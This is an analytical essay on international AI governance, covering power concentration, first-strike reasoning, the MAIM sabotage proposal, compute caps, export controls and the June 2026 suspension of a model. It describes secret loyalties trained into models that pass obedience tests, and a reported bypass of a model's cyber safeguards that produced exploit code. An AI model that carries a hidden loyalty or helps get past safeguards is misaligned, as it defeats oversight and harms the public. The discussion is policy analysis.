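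Competition of this kind is a good defence against a single company. If a chatbot were quietly biased towards one candidate in an election, someone could detect the bias by comparing it with equally good chatbots, and customers could switch to one of those. Neither would be possible under a monopoly. Diffusion is a weaker defence against a government that takes control of all the companies on its territory.

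It also conflicts with the misuse reason, because more companies could then publish the weights of a dangerous model. Governments could share access to running models instead, but whoever runs a model can switch it off, so a country relying on a foreign model would still be in a weak position.

A joint project would go further by eliminating the gap between the partners, since they would own the same system. Some researchers have proposed a single international effort to build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as a possible condition for lifting their limits. The partners would have to agree on who could give the system orders. If the American and Chinese governments both had to approve every important instruction, neither could use the system against the other, but they could still use it together against a third country or their own citizens.

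Some people who fear domination would rather widen the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of China, because AI will soon be powerful enough for repression on an unprecedented scale. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, write that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure. Anthropic would profit from policies that held back its Chinese competitors, but many people with no commercial stake share the worry and see an equal cap as a concession to China.

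Katzke and Futerman reply that a Chinese victory is only one way authoritarian rule could replace democracy. Both sides may be right, because an American lead might protect other democracies from Beijing and still leave Americans at the mercy of a company or their own president. The choice between a cap and a lead then depends on which danger is greater, and a government is badly placed to judge how dangerous it might become.

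### Coups with AI that already exists

An international cap would do little to prevent a coup that used models already in service. Suppose an army used AI to fly its drones and plan its operations, and the police used it to find suspects. If all these systems took instructions from one office, whoever held that office would no longer need thousands of officers to agree. The systems would not have to be superintelligent, and how capable they would have to be depends on how many people who could refuse an order still worked in the army and the civil service. Nobody can set a FLOP threshold that accounts for this.

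The most obvious way to carry out such a coup is for a head of government to order the systems to obey him personally. A legislature could forbid this by requiring military and police AI to refuse clearly illegal orders. It could also require several officials to approve the most dangerous instructions and keep records that judges could read. These rules extend the separation of powers and would work only if different people controlled the approvals, the records and the courts.

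A harder problem is a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency to serve one person. An employee or the chief executive of an AI company could train this into a model before the army bought it. The model might obey its ordinary operators for years and pass every test of obedience, because it would be well aligned with the wrong person. Independent auditors could examine the training data and test whether the model behaves differently when particular names or phrases appear. They might never guess the right phrase, so companies should also prevent any one person from changing the training alone.

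A group could also plan a coup with a model that nobody else had, such as one that a company had finished but not released. Giving the legislature, the courts and rival agencies access to the same model would help them notice and resist the plot. Plan A's openness would also help. Kokotajlo compares it to the list of ingredients on food, which shows buyers what is in the product.

A treaty could require all these checks, but other governments would have trouble enforcing them. The United States would not let Chinese officials inspect the AI that its army uses, and China's leaders would be very unlikely to let foreigners verify that Chinese AI could disobey them. Domestic checks are therefore mainly a matter for national law, and they offer little to people whose government does not accept limits on its power. Those people have a stronger reason to want an international cap, because it would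 at least keep more capable AI from rulers who would never accept such checks.

Plan A eventually relies on a different check. Around 2040, if people were very confident that AI was aligned, governments would put it in charge of their nuclear missiles and other ultimate powers. Human leaders would still decide everyday policy, but in a scenario described in Astral Codex Ten, if one of them attempted a coup, the AI would refuse to launch the missiles for him. This protection would be only as reliable as the audits, since anyone who had secretly tampered with the AI's values would also control the missiles.

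### Whether the treaty itself concentrates power

A treaty strong enough to stop a company from building superintelligence would give some officials a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their draft treaty's controls on chips, training runs and researchers. Those controls would already give a ruler much of what he needed to control every AI chip in his country.

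They reply that the present course is far more dangerous, because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their treaty would prevent anyone from building one and give societies time to create institutions that could govern it. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research. Multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and openness could make abuse of the new powers less likely.

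This is a good reply to anyone who expects a private company to build an obedient superintelligence soon, because an inspector who knows where the chips are has much less power than the owner of such a system. It is less convincing to someone who expects several companies to stay roughly level, since no group of ten people would then control all the best AI. Scher and colleagues also compare their treaty with the present course, but comparing it with a narrower treaty would be more useful. A ban on runaway automated research would address the same danger without forbidding researchers to publish.

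How much the monitoring would affect ordinary people depends on its design. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A would restrict consumer chips only if production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level. Governments might then ration the chips, have manufacturers redesign them so they could not train AI, or both. Until then, inspectors would mostly visit data centres.

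The people who run the treaty might be more dangerous than the inspectors. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that the deal is incomplete because it has no procedure for making decisions. Each government could see how the other used its chips, but someone would still have to decide when to raise the ceiling. If each government had a veto, either could block an increase until it got something it wanted. If neither had one, whoever ran the procedure would control the ceiling.

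Other countries would have even less say. Plan A gives them a status that Astral Codex Ten describes as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The United States and China could admit others to the MIRI draft's Executive Council, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the council can respond quickly. That is sensible in an emergency, but for India or Brazil it might mean exchanging the risk of one dominant power for rule by two, at least on AI.

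The two powers might also be slow to give up their position. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders could require progress on the concentration of power before lifting the limits, but the leaders judging that progress would be the ones the limits had kept ahead of everyone else. A drafter worried about dominance would give that decision to a body neither government controlled, or let the limits lapse unless a majority of the other parties voted to renew them.

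## If the worry is war: limiting capability or limiting surprise

A government that expects a rival's AI to overpower it may attack while it still can, even if the AI is obedient. The rival's promise of peaceful use would not reassure that government, because nobody could enforce the promise once the rival had the system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

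### When a first strike looks worthwhile

Suppose a government is deciding whether to attack a rival's data centres. Let *p* be the probability that the rival makes a decisive breakthrough if nobody stops it, *L* the loss the government would then suffer, and *C* the cost of attacking, including whatever the rival does in return. If the attack is certain to work, it looks worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*

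Suppose total defeat is a loss of 100 and a government believes there is a 30% chance that a rival's breakthrough will lead to it. The expected loss is 30. If attacking to prevent the breakthrough means a loss of 20, the government attacks, even though the breakthrough would probably never have happened. It also attacks if its spies report a 30% chance but the true chance is 5%. If the attack has only an even chance of working, it prevents an expected loss of only 15, so the government holds back.

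Governments do not calculate like this, and nobody can reliably estimate *L*. The inequality still helps compare treaty clauses, because different clauses change different terms.

| Measure | Term it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on capability | *p* | Makes a breakthrough less likely, unless someone can cheat successfully |
| Advance notice of training runs | The estimate of *p* | Corrects false alarms but confirms true ones |
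| Reversible progress | *p* and *C* | Takes chips away from a state that breaks the deal, at less risk of war |
| Assured retaliation | *L* and *C* | Keeps the weaker side from being helpless and makes attacking it more dangerous |

Advance notice also affects when a government might attack. A government that will hear of a dangerous training run three months ahead has less reason to attack this month on a rumour. But it needs something else to do with those three months, such as negotiating, speeding up its own work or protecting its missiles, or the notice will only help it time an attack.

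Assured retaliation is the oldest of these remedies. A nuclear power whose missile submarines would survive any attack can tolerate a rival that leads in most technologies. AI might end that security by making submarines easier to find. An OpenAI discussion of international security describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. A century's worth of advances would then arrive by 2040, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deploys. The tenfold figure is hypothetical, but navies plan submarines decades ahead and could not adapt quickly if it proved correct.

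Governments could directly protect their ability to retaliate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the treaty to show that states had to deliberately maintain nuclear deterrence. A similar agreement on submarine detection would not restrict civilian AI. It would be harder to verify than a limit on missile launchers, because much of submarine detection is software, and it would cover only the weapons its drafters anticipated. Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any particular weapon than about a state that can invent new ones much faster than everyone else. A government that shares this worry needs a rule about the AI itself.

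### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also contains their nonproliferation plan, Hendrycks and colleagues propose getting such a rule without relying on a treaty. They expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their survival, and they want to make the threat of sabotage orderly enough to prevent a war. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

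Each power spies on the other's projects and threatens to disable any bid for superintelligence. If both expect to lose such a project before it is finished, neither has much reason to start one. The threats escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and broader hostilities. The milder steps give the other side a chance to back down. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think tank's review of the debate, includes energy infrastructure among the physical targets.

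Both sides should explain the escalation ladder beforehand, so that neither mistakes an attack on a training cluster for the opening of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to develop better cyberattacks, so they can stop a project without missiles, and to keep large stocks of chips away from extremists whom threats would not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they appear to be preparing a bid for dominance.

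MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but it works differently. Nuclear deterrence raises *C*, because the attacker expects retaliation. MAIM lowers *p* by interrupting the project, and its lower rungs are meant to keep *C* small. MAIM therefore makes minor attacks more likely, in the hope that major ones won't be needed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this is pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect MAIM to serve for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

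Critics doubt that governments could see enough of a rival's AI progress to know when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives its author's views rather than the institute's, first considers the red line Hendrycks has suggested, fully automated AI research. Companies are automating research gradually, so a rival would not have a clear reason to act on any particular day. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less than developers. The essay also argues that the proposal is circular, because a state is supposed to use threats to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threats.

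Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is currently easy to see and attack, because it needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most companies is lax. They also think that AI systems doing their own research would take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond. That estimate is contested, and security may improve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement requires security good enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough to let governments watch and sabotage each other. A company that improved its security after a theft could make its country's rivals more nervous.

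A second group of objections concerns escalation. Most historical sabotage of this kind happened in wartime, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and destroying data centres would be a dramatic step from current relations between the United States and China. Sabotage may also only delay AI development. The MIRI essay estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises the essay's author has seen, the two countries often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on more slowly.

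A state may continue a project despite a delay if it hopes the project will give it permanent security. Its rival would then have to threaten things unrelated to the project, such as other industries or military bases, and such threats are more likely to end in war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would cause these tensions anyway. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could provoke an attack with or without MAIM, and a ladder at least gives governments a way to signal alarm. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money protecting its project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation, though it treats that risk as a substantial drawback of deterrence. This is a good reply to someone who would let the race continue, but it does not show that MAIM is safer than a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja see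 sabotage as a route to a treaty, since wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

If sabotage is as weak as the MIRI essay suggests, a first strike is less tempting too. Governments might still attack because they overrate their own weapons, or because delaying a rival even briefly is valuable to a country that is close behind. The danger of war is greatest if each government believes that its own strike would succeed and that its rival's threats are empty.

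The red lines are also vague. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where everyone recognises a nuclear attack. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this kind of deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be one who has not heard of it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. This is a fair point about deliberate attacks, since a state knows when it is shutting down another country's power grid. But a company that automates a little more of its research each month may not know when it has crossed a line, and neither may its government.

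The MIRI essay would move the red lines much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could see a violation more easily, but a threat to bomb a chip factory years before any danger is harder to believe than a threat to bomb a project on the verge of superintelligence. Such a line is also close to the compute cap in the MIRI draft treaty, which is also backed by threats of force.

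MAIM would lose some support if AI were obedient. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would fear automated research because it might produce something nobody could control. Without that fear, each government would still have a reason to sabotage its rival's project, but only the rival's threats would give it a reason to slow its own.

### Declaring large training runs

In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website about military strategy, uses this history to examine a modest agreement on AI.

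The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain number of FLOP on chips that the agreement covered. They could do a run of any size as long as they declared it and allowed monitoring. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with inventories of chips and request access if they did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

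This is a weaker bargain than a cap, because each side gets warning but no restraint on the other. It is also less burdensome, because a badly chosen threshold only causes unnecessary paperwork, while in a cap it may forbid useful research. In the earlier example, a government that mistook a 5% danger for a 30% one would have attacked. Accurate notice would have stopped it, because the expected loss from not attacking was 5, less than the loss of 20 from attacking.

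The article sets demanding conditions. Both governments must expect AI development to continue, neither can expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and both must think they would gain less from secrecy than they might lose in a sudden scramble to catch up. If a large enough lead did bring lasting dominance, the country behind might still want warning, but the leader would have no reason to give it.

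These conditions limit how well notice can prevent war. A government attacks first when it thinks a rival's breakthrough would bring it a huge and lasting loss, which is also when the leading country is least willing to declare its plans. Notice therefore works best between governments that suspect the danger is moderate but are not sure. It can stop a war caused by rumour. Two governments that believed the next large training run would decide the contest between them would need a limit on capability, or secure means of retaliation.

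Better monitoring also reveals more secrets. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so one state can count another's from a distance. A fermenter may hold beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who checks it may learn trade secrets. Data centres are easy to find, like silos, but the same chips may serve customers, spies and soldiers. An inspector trying to measure one training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

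AI makes the problem worse because the tools that detect a forbidden run can extract other information from the same records. Routine compliance reports, combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity use, might reveal when a laboratory will finish its next model. Governments also have to worry about what a future AI will infer from data they hand over today. The War on the Rocks article concludes that monitors should collect only what they need to check compliance, in a form that lets the inspected state see exactly what they have taken. It is still unclear whether engineers could achieve this against a determined foreign government.

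The notices could also miss a dangerous model, because a more efficient training method might produce one from a run below the threshold. The agreement covers only training, so a company could also set a million copies of an existing model to work on AI research without declaring anything. A drafter could add a duty to report very large automated research projects.

An agreement between two countries would not reassure the rest either. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading countries' projects or stealing their models. Russia would also need to receive the notices and believe them.

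### Caps and breakout time

A cap can lower *p* for both sides, but only if breakout time is longer than the time others need to notice, decide on a response and carry it out. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons or secretly breaks the cap needs to gain a dangerous advantage.

Let *q* be the chance that a cheat finishes in time, *G* what it gains if it does, and *F* what it loses if the others stop it. Cheating is worthwhile if *q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *F*. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 25, cheating breaks even at a 20% chance of success.

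A limit just below a decisive capability makes this worse in two ways. A government that cheats has little further to go, so *q* is high. *G* is also higher than in an open race, because rivals that might have been a few months behind have stopped at the limit. A government that would not have started a race might break such a treaty because it feared that another government was about to break it.

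Plan A would keep the limit near the decisive level for years while the world kept building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson expects the world's computing power to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 under the plan, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough computing power to start one.

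Davidson points out that this matters less to pessimists. Someone who thinks the present race is 99% likely to kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one. But for someone who puts the danger at 10% and doubts that a rapid explosion would happen without the treaty, the treaty could be the main source of risk.

Plan A's remedy is its reversibility principle, which Kokotajlo explains in the interview posted by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Data centres built since the deal would be destroyed, so each power would build them within its rival's reach. According to *AI 2040*, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the Americans and Canadians would move at once to seize China's data centres in Canada. China would then destroy its own chips there to keep the Americans from getting them, and the reverse would happen at the American data centres in Mongolia.

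Davidson doubts that governments would do their part. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to give up its own data centres to eliminate the American ones. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to keep the Americans from soon rebuilding, so both countries would lose most of their physical economies. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, each country has older chips in storage that would survive, and most of these are American, so China's computing power would fall from about half that of the United States to about a tenth.

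Seizure is more attractive than bombing because the attacker might capture something valuable, so Davidson may underestimate how readily a government would act. But that readiness is part of the problem for someone worried about war. If each side can easily reach the other's most valuable property, the side that moves first may keep its own for a few more hours, and by 2040 a few hours might decide the outcome. Lowering *C* makes it easier to punish a cheat, but also to attack an honest state by mistake.

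Davidson thinks the threat would be credible only while both governments were convinced that a fast intelligence explosion risked an AI takeover. If AI were obedient, they would lose that conviction, and a government that discovered cheating might prefer to race. He suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would remove the temptation to hesitate, but a false alarm could start an attack on a nuclear power's property.

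Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if the monitoring and the mutual destruction are both reliable and the extra computing power brings large benefits. One such benefit is staying ahead of secret projects. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, partly by using sales records. The group also calculates that a government that hid the other 1.5% and used it to build the most dangerous AI it could would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. These claims come from supporters of the plan and depend on how closely progress follows computing power.

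They also depend on keeping the best models secure. In the scenario's faster course, AI takes two months to go from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence. If a secret project stole an expert-level model and had 1.5% of the computing power assumed for those two months, it would need about three years to make the same progress, by the rule of thumb Davidson uses. The AI Futures Project recommends against publishing the weights of frontier models partly for this reason.

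A lower cap lengthens breakout time, though a limit on training runs adds less than it seems to. Suppose a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, as in the earlier example, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about twelve days. The danger of the resulting model would depend on the methods available, so the draft's research ban would lengthen breakout time by forcing the government to rediscover those methods. A limit on how many chips each side may hold would also lengthen it, without banning publication. With a tenth of the chips, the same run would take about four months.

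Davidson leans towards starting with a halt to new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add computing power later if they needed it, but they would be very reluctant to destroy it once companies depended on it. However, better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Davidson also thinks larger models may be easier to understand than small, efficient ones, though this matters less to a government that already trusts its AI. If war is the only worry, limiting chips looks better than holding everyone just below the threshold while the stock of chips grows.

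### Military rules and the US–China dialogue

Some rules reduce the danger of war without limiting anyone's AI. The November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons was a political statement with no inspections. It addresses the risk that a machine follows its instructions perfectly and launches on a false alarm, which is a different path to war from the one in the inequality. It would not prevent an officer with five minutes to decide from approving whatever the software recommended, and it does not cover AI that hunts submarines or breaks into military networks.

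A promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems with AI would do more to discourage pre-emption, since the fear of losing the ability to retaliate is a large part of *L*. Neither government could check beforehand that the other was keeping the promise. But it would give both a reason to tell their hackers to stay away, and a government that discovered an intrusion could point to a specific broken agreement.

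The US–China AI dialogue announced in September 2026 could take up rules like these, though by early October it had not produced a public agreement on military AI. The crisis mechanism that Paul Triolo hopes for would be a realistic start. If criminals used an American model to shut down a Chinese port during a dispute over Taiwan, US officials would want to explain quickly that their government was not responsible, and Chinese officials would want to ask before responding.

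Kokotajlo wants something much more ambitious, with hundreds of officials on each side talking constantly instead of signing a document and going home. In the interview with Rodriguez, he compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs planned together and sent each other material although their governments had recently been close to enemies. The allies managed this without much trust, while the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project.

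## Using export controls and shared access

A government that can't persuade a rival to accept a limit can still control what its own companies sell abroad. It can also offer to sell more to states that accept conditions, so proposals for export controls often come with a promise to share AI. Together, the two tools might get other governments to regulate AI without capping anyone's development.

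### What a government can withhold

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control because they are physical objects made in very few factories. A state that cannot buy them in quantity will struggle to build the largest clusters, so chip controls are well suited to limiting frontier development. They do little to keep a small group from reaching a fixed level of capability, because the number of chips needed to reach it falls each year.

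Controls on chipmaking equipment work more slowly than controls on chips, but they last longer. A buyer of chips needs better ones within a few years, while a buyer of machines can go on making chips for much longer. A government that withholds chips but sells the machines creates a protected market for its rival's chipmakers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that TSMC depends on machines from one company, ASML in the Netherlands. The article predicts that this concentration will be temporary, because controls give the excluded country a strong reason to make its own machines.

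Export controls meant to stop terrorists should target model weights, but one country's controls work only until someone abroad publishes a comparable model, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. The United States has no export category for weights. The Biden administration created one in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the government never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

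A government can also control two kinds of remote access. A customer can rent chips in someone else's data centre and train whatever it likes on them, or send questions to a finished model whose weights stay with the owner. Customers can rent chips instead of buying them, so a chip control that ignores renting has a large gap. Access to a finished model gives the customer much less freedom, and the owner can watch for misuse.

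### American chips and China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip two generations behind Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January, including independent tests in the United States, a 25% tariff on chips passing through the country, and a limit on shipments to China of half the quantity sold for use in America. That limit is unusual because it controls the gap between the two countries without setting a ceiling for either.

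Few chips arrived at first. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China itself was restricting imports because it wanted its companies to use Chinese processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in a single quarter, but on 17 November it announced, without explanation, that it had stopped shipping them.

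American checks on buyers had also been weak. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a New York Times investigation of one approved customer, New Matrix. Reporters found its registered office empty, and corporate records tied its owners to an investment firm under US restrictions.

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

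On 19 November, a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, largely closed this route. Data centres anywhere now need a licence if they use controlled American chips to provide computing power above a threshold to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, Russia or about twenty other places. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres also need a licence to use the chips to train models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

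The threshold is better suited to slowing Chinese companies than to preventing misuse. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a Chinese company could not use them to keep up with the leaders. They could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about fifteen days, and a run of that size may be enough to produce a dangerous capability in a few years, as the compute required falls. Someone from the United States or France who planned to misuse AI would not need a licence at all, because the threshold applies only to customers from the listed places.

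### How one state's protection alarms another

Export controls that slow China's AI development reduce American fear of Chinese domination, but they give China more reason to fear domination by the United States. American officials may regard the controls as purely defensive, but the risk of war depends on how Beijing sees them.

Under the first-strike inequality, an export control that protects one government can give its rival a reason to attack. Suppose each government would lose 100 if its rival made a decisive breakthrough and 20 by attacking to prevent one. Before the control, China puts the chance of an American breakthrough at 15% and the United States puts the chance of a Chinese one at 10%, so neither attacks. If the control changes these estimates to 25% and 5%, China now has a reason to attack. The United States faces less risk of a Chinese breakthrough, but it would not have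 attacked at the earlier level of risk either. If the United States had been the one close to attacking, the same control might have prevented a war.

Controls can also bring the crisis forward, because a government that expects to fall further behind every year does better to act early, whether by sabotage, a blockade or a demand. A complete ban on chip sales would add to the danger over Taiwan, because China would lose less from a war that destroyed TSMC's factories if Chinese companies could no longer buy the chips made there.

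Supporters reply that a longer lead gives the United States room to slow down and test its models. This is possible, and ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers rely on following American ones gives it some support. But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down and test, and no export control has yet required an American company to slow down at home.

China's response to the November rule was hostile but limited. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures without naming any. China also had an obvious way to retaliate, because its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later that month. Controls evidently do not rule out talks, since Trump met Xi Jinping on the day the rule took effect and both sides pledged more cooperation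 on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. An economist quoted there still thought China had to stop a "spiral" of further restrictions, and a treaty could help by limiting them.

### What a provider can share and take back

Access-sharing takes several forms. They differ in how much independence the recipient gains and in how easily the provider can change its mind.

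| What the provider shares | What the recipient gains | What the provider can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model | Use of a current model without owning chips | All of it, within hours |
| Time on chips abroad | The means to train or run models of its choice | The chips, but not weights the recipient has already copied |
| Chips on the recipient's territory | The same, under its own laws | Repairs, replacements and newer generations |
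| Weights | A model it can run and alter without permission | Only later versions |
| Revenue | Money, but no AI of its own | Future payments |

Sharing revenue carries the least misuse risk, because the money helps no more with making a pathogen than money from any other source, but it also does the least to prevent dominance. A country living on payments from foreign AI companies may be comfortable, but it has no model to check what those companies tell its citizens, and it becomes more vulnerable as it depends more on the payments.

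A government that holds a copy of a model's weights can ignore threats to cut off its access, though the model will gradually become outdated. But any employee with access to the copy could leak it, and every additional government that receives one has to guard it as carefully as the first. If each of twenty recipients had an independent 3% chance a year of losing control of its copy, there would be about a 46% chance of at least one loss within a year.

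Hosted access lets a country's doctors and programmers use a model while the developer keeps the safeguards in place. Capabilities can still leak, because a customer can ask the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. But the developer can look for signs of this and close the accounts, which it cannot do once it has handed over the weights.

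The drawback of hosted access is that the provider's government can end it. In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

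The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The technique got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an interest in minimising the problem, maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could do the same and that the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. The administration said the company had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

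On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on model releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless requests. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Cyber Security News (2026) describes the terms.

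The episode is partly encouraging for someone worried about misuse. The government could stop a model's use worldwide in an evening, and the developer could repair the safeguards and restore access. Neither would have been possible if Anthropic had published the weights.

But nationality was a poor basis for the order. A way round the safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, and most of the foreigners who lost access had no interest in attacking anyone. They included people defending networks in allied countries, and Axios reports that the loss hurt those countries' cyber capabilities. A rule written to prevent misuse would have restricted the dangerous function for all users and left the rest of the model available. This was practical, since Anthropic now sends a request to an older model when Fable's filters block it.

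A government worried about dominance would draw a harsher lesson about relying on a model that Washington can cut off. Customers in friendly countries lost access without warning because of a letter they could not read, and they regained it when one American official changed his mind. The Commerce Department did not consult other agencies first, and S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior official thought it did not have to. Countries that had rebuilt their hospitals or tax offices around such a model would have to consider, in any dispute with Washington, how long they could manage without it.

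The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that American law restricts the release of a technology to foreigners, but a user who receives an answer never sees the weights or the code. Giving someone the weights probably is a release. The government might reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, but the essay argues that this is hard to reconcile with existing rules, which do not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release.

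The November rule on renting chips raises a similar question. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. If a treaty required the United States to control hosted access or rented chips, Congress would be wise to pass a law clearly authorizing those controls. Otherwise, a court might strike them down after other countries had made concessions in return for them.

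### Chips in exchange for regulation

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, in a programme called Atoms for Peace. In "Chips for Peace" (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposes a similar arrangement led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate their controls on AI hardware so that states outside the group could not undercut the other two commitments.

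Belfield (2024) proposes a comparable bargain based on four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The first, national regulation, would require companies to notify their government before very large training runs and to protect the weights from theft. Auditors would then check how the largest data centres were being used, and regulators could eventually block the release of a model that failed its tests.

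An International AI Agency would check that each country's regulation met a common standard. Under a third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, a state whose regulation the agency had not certified could not import advanced chips. Every advanced chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would randomly audit chips to check that they were still where their owners claimed. Finally, the United States, its allies and their companies would gradually merge their largest training runs into one joint project.

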